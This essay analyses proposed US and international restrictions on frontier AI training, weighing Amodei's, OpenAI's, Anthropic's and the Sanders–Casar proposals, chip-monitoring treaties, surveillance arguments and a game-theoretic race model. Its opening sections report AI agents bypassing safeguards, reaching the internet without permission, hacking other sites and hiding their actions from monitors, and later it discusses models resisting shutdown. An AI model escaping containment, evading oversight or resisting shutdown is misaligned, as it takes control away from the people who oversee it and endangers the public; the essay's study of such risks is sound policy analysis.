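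Other incidents were smaller. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In October the research firm Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently blame them (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*).

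Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about agents that behave just as badly and are far more capable. In September 2026 he thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A sceptic can read the same incident as an ordinary failure of containment. On this view, the agents cheated on an assignment, and OpenAI needed a more secure test environment, just as a laboratory that loses a virus needs better containment. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change society slowly, and they preferred strengthening defences against attack to restricting who may build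 models. The events of 2026 have weakened their position, because agents that hide their actions undermine the monitoring that sceptics rely on. But no one has shown that the agents were pursuing anything beyond the assignment. The incident is good evidence for strict containment rules but only indirect evidence that a more capable model would be uncontrollable.

Expert surveys give only weak estimates of the risk. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median answer was 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10 percent or more. In a forecasting tournament held the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting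 world events, gave 0.38 percent. The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, far less than the 40-million-fold gap between the two estimates of flu risk. But the flu researchers could at least argue about infection rates, while these forecasts are informed guesses, and all of them predate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Suppose a restriction removed one-hundredth of the danger. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would be

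8 billion × 0.03 × 0.01 = 2.4 million on the experts' figure, and

8 billion × 0.0038 × 0.01 ≈ 300,000 on the superforecasters'.

Either number would justify a great deal of restriction, which is a reason for caution. Learned Hand's formula went wrong in the same way, by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm. The incidents are a sounder basis for law because outsiders can investigate them. They are also stronger evidence than the biologists had in 1974, when no altered organism had escaped and hurt anyone. They justify the aim of all four proposals, but how far they justify each measure is a separate question.

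OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes the broader aim of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers intend, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Like the moral objections to germline editing, this fear would remain even if the technology were proved safe. But it is a better public reason than an appeal to nature, because citizens of every faith have an interest in governing themselves.

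### Whether the measures would serve the aim

The Hugging Face agents escaped during a test, so a power that applied only when a company wanted to sell a model would come too late. Amodei's plan deals with this by covering training and internal use. Anthropic's draft covers "release or use", and Hashim says it has useful provisions on containment failures. The draft's weakness is that it requires the danger to be imminent.

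In September a judge could reasonably have found that no existing model posed an imminent risk of taking over the internet, because Amodei's own warning put that danger 6 to 12 months away. Once the danger was imminent, an evaluator would have to finish an assessment and report it within 72 hours, the Commerce Department would have to prepare a case, and a court would have to hear it. American law requires imminence before punishing incitement partly because other people usually have time to answer a speaker, but argument cannot stop a botnet.

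In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article on a Chinese news site, 陈 (2026) observes that no AI incident disclosed so far would have reached the bill's threshold. That is slightly unfair, because the bill addresses what a model might do, and an incident that did little damage can reveal a much larger risk. But the judge would have to infer that risk "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and few judges could do so with confidence.

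The waiting period would partly serve the aim. Companies increasingly use AI to build better AI, and if each model quickly improves the next, abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of a wait using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the wait, presumably because successive models would each have to wait. These estimates are all highly uncertain.

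Lifland supports the wait but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. If he is right, Amodei's plan is unwise because it does too little, but that doesn't make it illegitimate. The proportionality test protects people from needless coercion, so a measure can pass it while leaving most of the danger in place.

The Sanders–Casar ban has the most direct connection to its aim, leaving aside what developers in other countries would do. Any rule that applies only to very large companies leaves a gap. The framework behind Anthropic's draft, which the company published in June 2026, would cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. According to 陈, five companies meet those conditions. Safety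 advocates point out that people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. A legislature may still begin with the largest models, provided it has evidence that they are the most dangerous.

### Milder measures and the balance of costs

Governments have already tried milder measures. California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose safety information, and on 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Disclosure helps outsiders learn about accidents but doesn't prevent the next one, and a company can abandon a voluntary accord when a rival gets ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass official safety tests before they carry passengers. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be more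 like nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

The 60- to 90-day wait is a mild measure against runaway self-improvement, and it is hard to improve on. A company could still use older models to help train its next one, and it could sell the new model or lend it to medical researchers. The wait would not restrict drug research, so it would avoid most of the deaths that a general delay could cause. The agency's power to extend the wait needs more care, because an extension from 90 days to two years would be a different restriction that the agency should have to justify separately.

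Anthropic's draft passes this part of the test easily because it restricts so little, but it is unfair to the people a dangerous model might hurt. Before blocking a model, the court would have to consider the harm its order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, objects that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and, according to 陈, prevent other federal agencies from halting a model by themselves. It would therefore rule out measures that other elected authorities might reasonably prefer.

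Sanders and Casar have to explain why a licensing system would not achieve what a ban would. Their best argument is that nobody can yet tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one. Lifland thinks disputed judgments about which models to block are unavoidable given the state of the science. An official who had to rule on a superintelligent system would be guessing, and the consequences of a wrong guess might be irreversible.

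This is a strong reason to refuse every licence for now, but a weak one for a permanent ban. A law requiring officials to refuse a licence until the developer had shown that its system was safe would protect the public equally well and could adapt if the science improved. A defender of the ban can reply that rich companies wear down regulators and that Congress is a firmer barrier than an agency, but Congress could require its own vote before the first licence. The permanent ban therefore narrowly fails the necessity requirement, and the conditional prohibition in the 2025 statement does better.

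The temporary pause would hold back more research in the short run, because it would stop advanced work in general, including work that poses no special danger. How much it holds back depends almost entirely on how long Congress and the new department take.

The prison sentence raises a different fairness issue. Sanders and Casar compare it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but someone who builds a bomb knows what she is building, while an engineer on a training run may not know what the model will be able to do. Douglas Husak's requirement of serious blame would permit prison for an executive who hides a training run from inspectors, but not for an engineer who honestly misjudges a model's abilities. Since the crime of attempt usually requires intent, careful drafting could limit the penalty to cases like the executive's.

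### Whether a developer could tell what the law forbids

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

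A developer trying to comply with the first definition would need to know which humans to compare its model with. Suppose a company tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work. The model matches the average adult on 95 of them, a trained professional on 60 and the best person in the world on 10. It is superintelligent if the standard is the average adult and probably not if the standard is the world's best. If the standard is a professional, the answer depends on whether 60 tasks out of 100 count as a broad range.

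Read literally, the definition might already cover models on sale. Amodei wrote in June that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now produced most of the software at the leading AI companies and had made similar gains in fields such as physics, finance and law. Sanders and Casar presumably don't mean to outlaw existing products, since they plan a system for approving advanced AI. But a prosecutor, or a rival company looking to cause trouble, could rely on the statute's literal wording.

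Descriptions of the bill also differ on what it would ban. The Associated Press describes a ban on systems that exceed human ability, which would leave out systems that only match it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. If a model resisted a shutdown command in a test, its developer would have committed a crime under the office's description but would only have to repair the model under the summary's.

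A more serious problem is that a model's abilities often become clear only after training, so a company could start a lawful project and later discover that it had committed a crime. No one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, either.

A law could instead count something that developers know beforehand, such as the amount of computation, which the EU's AI Act already uses. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score means better prediction. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because OpenAI's limits would rise over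 time, and they would restrict nobody until someone set their values.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger, since a small model might be good at designing viruses and a large one might be harmless. Congress could still use computation to determine who needs a licence, and use tests for listed abilities, such as evading shutdown or helping to make a biological weapon, to determine who gets one. Developers would then know before starting whether they had to apply, and would commit a crime only by training without a licence.

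Anthropic's draft is by far the clearest of the four because it gives figures for deaths and damage and names three sources of risk. Amodei's plan ranks in the middle. Its term "unacceptable risk" is vague, though he would compensate with a well-defined administrative process. The waiting period must also be defined more precisely. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations, so a legislature would have to specify which of these routine jobs a new model could do during its wait.

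### What would end each restriction

The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the new regulator had clear rules and a review process. It would be easy to tell when this condition was met, but the companies under the pause could do nothing to meet it. Officials missed their deadline for the 2026 rules on dangerous pathogen research, and the affected projects stayed frozen for more than a year. The AI pause could last even longer, because creating a cabinet department takes longer than writing guidance. If Congress pauses the work, it should set a date by which it must vote on whether to continue the pause.

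The 2025 statement sets two conditions, broad scientific consensus and public support, but does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how to measure public support. The germline debate had the same difficulty. The two conditions are still more sensible than the old demand for "societal consensus", because they separate a question for experts from a question for citizens. As with germline editing, a few holdouts would not have a veto if a regulator published a finding and the legislature then voted.

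### What voters have asked for

Polls show wide support for restriction, but the wording matters. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9 percent preferred speed. Respondents could have chosen the rules because they worried about their personal data, and Gallup did not ask them about bans or prison.

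The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn dealt more directly with superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, but this combined figure doesn't show how many support a permanent ban. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute also organised the statement that called for a prohibition. Both polls came before the incidents of 2026, which may have raised support for restrictions.

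In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the view that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". That unhappiness could have been about many things, including jobs, electricity bills and the environmental effects of data centres. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the new Congress has full authority to pass a restriction, but voters did not endorse any particular one. A restriction would get its authority from members debating and passing a bill. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would need enough votes to override his veto.

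### The charge that companies want to shut out rivals

AI companies have been asking for rules with unusual urgency. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed within hours. A few days later, however, Altman, according to 陈, criticised companies that would slow down only if their competitors did, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the choice between speed and safety false. On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI.

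David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the state to write rules in its favour. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks objects that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. A $10 million audit would equal 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million.

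Size thresholds answer most of this objection. Under the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, the smaller company would pay nothing. But 陈 argues that the rules would still favour companies already at the top, because a newcomer would face high compliance costs just as it became a serious competitor. Legislators can reduce that advantage by phasing in the duties or subsidising the first audits. A rule that protects the public is legitimate even if the company that suggested it also profits, though a suspicious motive is a reason to examine the rule more closely.

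Anthropic's draft bill does less well under that examination. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such a bill would mainly protect the company from the government, which is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes.

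Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of its newer ideas were not yet ready for legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating such a text showed what compromise the company would accept. Amodei's November essay departs from the draft. He now wants a federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

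A company can also show its sincerity by delaying its own work. Anthropic postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the time would go mainly towards protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

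These steps have done the company little harm so far. Lifland's group estimates that the training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, although it thinks this figure is slightly too low. It expects a permanent 14-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. OpenAI's September delay followed a security failure, so it is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. A law would bind the companies even when restraint became expensive, and Amodei himself argues that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

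### How far the precedents apply to AI

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best precedent for a short pause. Biologists used its seven months to come up with bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Amodei thinks a pause on AI in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, would have had no comparable use, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long by themselves. Researchers would have learned almost nothing about those dangers by studying them. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

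The comparison fails because evidence of safety builds up differently in the two fields. Once biologists had cloned frog genes safely many times, they had good reason to expect the next experiment to be safe. A new AI model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, so a good record with older models is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe. An AI model may also search for a way out of the laboratory, which bacteria don't do. The biologists could start with strict rules and relax them, but a regulator of AI may have to tighten the rules as models improve.

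In both gain-of-function research and AI training, staff can misjudge containment, and the organizations doing the work hold the records. Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate the danger of gain-of-function research because the records they used gave both the number of infections and the years of laboratory work. To calculate a similar rate for AI, an outsider would need to know how often agents escape and how many times they run without escaping. One escape in a thousand large tests would call for different rules from one in a million. Congress could require companies to report both numbers, which would intrude far less than a pause.

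In 2014 the government could pause flu research by withholding grants, but private money pays for frontier AI, so stopping it takes a statute with penalties. A penal law needs clearer wording than a funding rule, yet the Sanders–Casar definition is vaguer than the list of seven outcomes in the 2026 pathogen policy, which itself left experts unsure of its meaning. A mistake would also do more harm. Pausing a few flu experiments left most of biology untouched, whereas a general pause on advanced AI would hold back a tool that scientists use in many fields.

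Heritable genome editing is the closest parallel to the 2025 statement, because its opponents also demanded agreement on safety and public support before anyone went ahead. A demanding threshold is easier to defend for superintelligence than it was for embryo editing, because a faulty edit would affect only a few families, while a superintelligent system that escaped control might leave no parliament able to act. But a ban on superintelligence might also deny cures to millions of patients, far more people than the few couples affected by a ban on embryo editing. It would also be harder to know when one was breaking the law. A doctor knows that transferring an edited embryo to a womb is forbidden, but a company training a model might not know that it was doing something forbidden under the Sanders–Casar definition.

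## What enforcing a restriction on AI training would cost a free society

If developers can easily evade a limit on AI training, the limit takes freedom from the people who obey it and protects nobody. Courts test for this when they ask whether a measure serves its aim. If the state watches more people, the limit becomes harder to evade but also harder to justify.

### Counting chips

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A government with access to these factories could track most new chips to the data centres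 that buy them, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to enforce a halt. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure the power supply and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the owner had described it truthfully.

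The 16-chip limit determines how long it would take to cheat. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running without a break would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or two years, to reach the forbidden scale. He Jiankui needed only a cheap tool and a willing clinic to edit embryos, but someone training a frontier model in secret would have to hide a warehouse full of hardware and its electricity supply. Nobody has built a system like this, and Scher and colleagues concede that the technology for checking chips remotely isn't secure enough yet. Still, as a way of catching very large training runs it looks workable.

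Most of the burden would fall on companies, but some would fall on universities. Sixteen chips pass 10²² operations in about a week, so a university group with a modest cluster might need permission for a single experiment. Above that level, the group could use only training techniques on an approved list. This would seriously limit inquiry, because academics often train a model to find out whether a new technique works.

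### Why a limit on training leads to limits on research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold every year. After five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹,

which is small enough to need no permission. Sixteen chips could train it in three days. A single invention can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

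For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

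*Why a research ban?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the same reason more bluntly. If people could train powerful AI on ordinary computers, measures to prevent superintelligence would become burdensome and fail sooner. The supplement accepts that no law can stop scientists thinking about algorithms in private, but predicts that a ban on publishing clever new ones would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. It leaves the remaining few to the police and intelligence agencies.

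The police would have to pick out the remaining 0.1 percent from everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. Among the conference attendees, 0.1 percent is about 70 people. The draft suggests finding them by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, so an engineer in California might have to explain her work to the Chinese government.

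A training limit mostly restricts secret commercial runs, which have a weak claim to protection as inquiry. A ban on algorithm research would restrict a professor who tests an idea on a small model and publishes the result, and her claim to that protection is about as strong as any. American courts would probably treat a ban on publishing her paper as a prior restraint.

The draft also states that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. A footnote suggests that governments might treat deliberate attempts to create it as a crime against humanity. If national courts adopted both ideas, a student who exceeded the limits in an experiment on grammar would have to prove that she had not been trying to create superintelligence, or risk being convicted of a crime against humanity.

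How much of this is necessary depends on how long the restriction lasts. In two years, the computation needed to train a model of a given capability would fall about ninefold, or about 65-fold if someone also came up with an invention as important as the transformer. Legislators who set the limit a hundred times below the scale they thought dangerous could therefore run a two-year pause without banning research. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and no fixed limit on computation would stay effective that long without a research ban. People who defend a short pause therefore don't have to defend a research ban.

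### Bostrom's case for surveillance

If dangerous AI became cheap enough to train at home, even a research ban would come too late. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a society could do about such a technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

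Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That is at least 8,000 people worldwide, so deterrence would fail. Secrecy would fail too, because other scientists would rediscover the method. The only remaining option would be to stop each attempt before it succeeded, which would require the police to see nearly everything people do.

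Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crime, the world has limited power to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction. To illustrate effective policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. A state that refused such measures because its constitution protected privacy would be what he calls "delinquent".

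Bostrom offers one reason in favour of surveillance, which is stronger the more probable his hypothesis is, but he doesn't recommend the collar and leaves the overall judgment open. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a system that governments built but kept in reserve would, he says, be "turnkey totalitarianism".

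In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects that a state with total surveillance need not use it to prevent disasters, since it could stay rich and powerful without doing so. He also thinks vaccines or protective equipment might be enough against an engineered virus. Bostrom's defenders reply that a black ball is by definition a technology that such protection can't stop. That reply keeps Bostrom's argument consistent, but it leaves open whether any real technology fits the definition, and a government could claim that almost anything did.

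Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks surveillance could make the danger worse. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that repression creates some of the people who want destruction. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is thin evidence, but Bostrom's argument treats the number of such people as roughly fixed, and a regime of surveillance collars might well increase it. Ćirković would rather have experts map which lines of technology are dangerous, so that governments can act on those and leave everyone else alone.

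Training a frontier model today takes thousands of chips from a few factories, unlike making a bomb from glass and a battery. Bostrom's argument therefore gives no reason to watch ordinary citizens now. It better supports controlling large clusters while training still requires them, so that nobody has to consider the collar later. Scher and colleagues agree. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers at all, and say that it would not be "morally desirable" to try.

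### Rivals abroad

A national law on AI training can be perfectly enforced at home and still fail because a foreign laboratory does what the law forbids. The Sanders–Casar bill, for instance, could not bind a company in Shanghai. Even Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

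Critics add that if one country stops alone, it could do more harm than good, since an authoritarian government might then be first to build superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a unilateral ban. If the danger arrives from somewhere else six months later, citizens will have given up the technology's benefits for very little.

The objection about foreign competition is much weaker against rules that deal with a country's own accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked another company, the danger came from an American laboratory, and American containment rules could have reduced it whatever China did. The objection is also much weaker against a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if the lead over foreign companies is longer than the wait. A six-month lead would cover one such wait, but perhaps not three in a row.

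### When stopping serves a state's own interest

The foreign-rival objection rests on the assumption that each country does better by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 statement.

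In the model two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, *C*, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes a lead count for less as it grows.

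A state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both states, a risk that pausing does not carry.

Take two equal rivals, so that Δ is 0, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2. If both pause or both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 68 percent. Suppose a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good, so that *C* is 1. A state that races against a pausing rival can then expect

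0.68 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1) ≈ 0.48,

because it gets nothing if the rival wins safely. The other payoffs work out in the same way.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| The state races | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Each state's best choice is whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. With these settings it holds while *C* is between about 0.76 and 2.2. Below that range both states race (Preemption), and above it both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). When the rivals are unequal, a fourth outcome, Subversion, is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

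The model seems to make a strong case for pausing only because it assumes, oddly, that a state that pauses can still win. Human extinction would surely be more than 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, which is enough to favor pausing in the model, but "pausing" there means building superintelligence with perfect safety, only more slowly. In a real moratorium, nobody builds it. If a state that pauses cannot win, a racing rival wins for certain, and the pausing state's payoff is −0.15 × *C*. If it raced too, its payoff would be 0.425 − 0.15 × *C*. Racing is better by 0.425 however terrible the catastrophe, because stopping alone does nothing to reduce the risk. A joint halt could still hold, but if each state valued the standstill at 0.50, as in the table, *C* would have to reach about 2.3 instead of 0.76.

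This correction may be too harsh, since a company without a close rival might take more care, and then a lone pause would reduce the risk somewhat. Other assumptions are doubtful too. The 15 percent is Roussel and colleagues' own figure, based on surveys of researchers. The model treats each state as a single rational actor that chooses only once, whereas governments change and can cheat later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of this.

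They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. The model's most useful lesson is that a joint halt can serve both countries' interests only if each can check what the other is doing, so enforcing one would require inspections abroad.

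### Two fears about power

People who care about liberty disagree about AI restrictions partly because they fear different concentrations of power. Some fear the state that enforces the rules. The draft treaty would let officials see what every large data centre is doing, and might let them switch off its chips remotely. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The two could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote, so Canadians would be under rules that a Chinese official, but no Canadian, had approved. The head of the treaty's technical body could also move the boundary of forbidden research overnight, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk, so scientists could hardly know in advance what the law forbids.

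A limit on new training would also favour the companies that already have the best models. The draft lets people keep using existing AI but bars anyone from training a new system on the scale of the leading ones, so the law would protect a few firms from competitors. A government that does this should at least regulate those firms' prices and make them serve everyone on equal terms.

Other people fear that without a restriction, AI could lead to authoritarianism. Democracies are safer because rulers need many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, civil servants can leak and workers can strike. Someone who controlled a superintelligence that did all their jobs would need none of them. A court could order him to stop, but it would have nobody to enforce the order. The danger exists even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants, and may be greatest then. Scher and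 colleagues estimate that on the present course between one and ten people would control such a system, and conclude that this course carries "far greater" risk of authoritarianism than the treaty they propose.

Two of the same authors had been less sure a few months earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four possible futures by how likely each was to lock in a bad regime permanently. They gave a middling rating to both an international halt and continued private development with light regulation, and a high one only to a race led by the US government. These are rough judgments, but they suggest that fear of concentrated power is a better argument against a national AI race than for an international halt.

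The fear of state surveillance has more evidence behind it than the fear of superintelligence, because governments have often abused surveillance powers and nobody has yet misused a superintelligence. But a court or an election can take powers away from an agency, and might be unable to take any away from the owner of a superintelligence. Both points together favour restricting the largest training runs, where the state needs to watch only a few buildings. They favour interviewing thousands of researchers much less, because enforcement would then begin to resemble the abuse of power that the restriction is meant to prevent.

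### How temporary measures become permanent

Restrictions that governments introduce for an emergency tend to outlast it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that was meant to be short. Parliament extended it six times and copied several of its powers into ordinary law before it ended in 2017. In the United States, Congress put expiry dates on some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 but kept renewing them. The expiry dates helped end three of those powers, but only in 2020, more than eighteen years after the act passed.

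Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a condition that might lead to harm. They warn that treating existential risks as security threats spreads emergency measures and may erode normal politics. A war ends when the enemy surrenders, but an existential risk has no comparable end point. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in their essay *Democratising Risk*, use "response risk" for the danger that the response does more harm than good, and recommend making judgments about existential risk more democratic.

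The draft treaty shows how the end of a restriction can be pushed back. It has "unlimited duration", and the suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field that has solved problems of AI alignment for years, agreement that the methods work, and controls against misuse. World leaders might also require a solution to unemployment. These are reasonable things to want, but a government that banned research in order to prevent extinction should not continue the ban because of unemployment. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force. A newly elected parliament therefore could not simply repeal its predecessor's decision.

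A better law would set different expiry rules for its parts. The limit on very large training runs guards against irreversible harm, so it should continue until the legislature votes to end it, and that vote should have a fixed date. The powers to ban publication, interview researchers and record where they work should lapse after two years unless the legislature renews them. The records should then be destroyed, since a later government could use them for something else. A treaty could follow the same pattern, with each national parliament voting on the scheduled dates.

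Legislators would also need to know what they were voting on. For example, a law could set a maximum rate of containment failures and require a regulator to publish the actual rate before each vote. For the research ban, the government should publish how many people it had questioned and how many violations it had found. If it had found none, the ban might have deterred everyone or might never have been needed, and someone other than the agency that enforces it should decide which.
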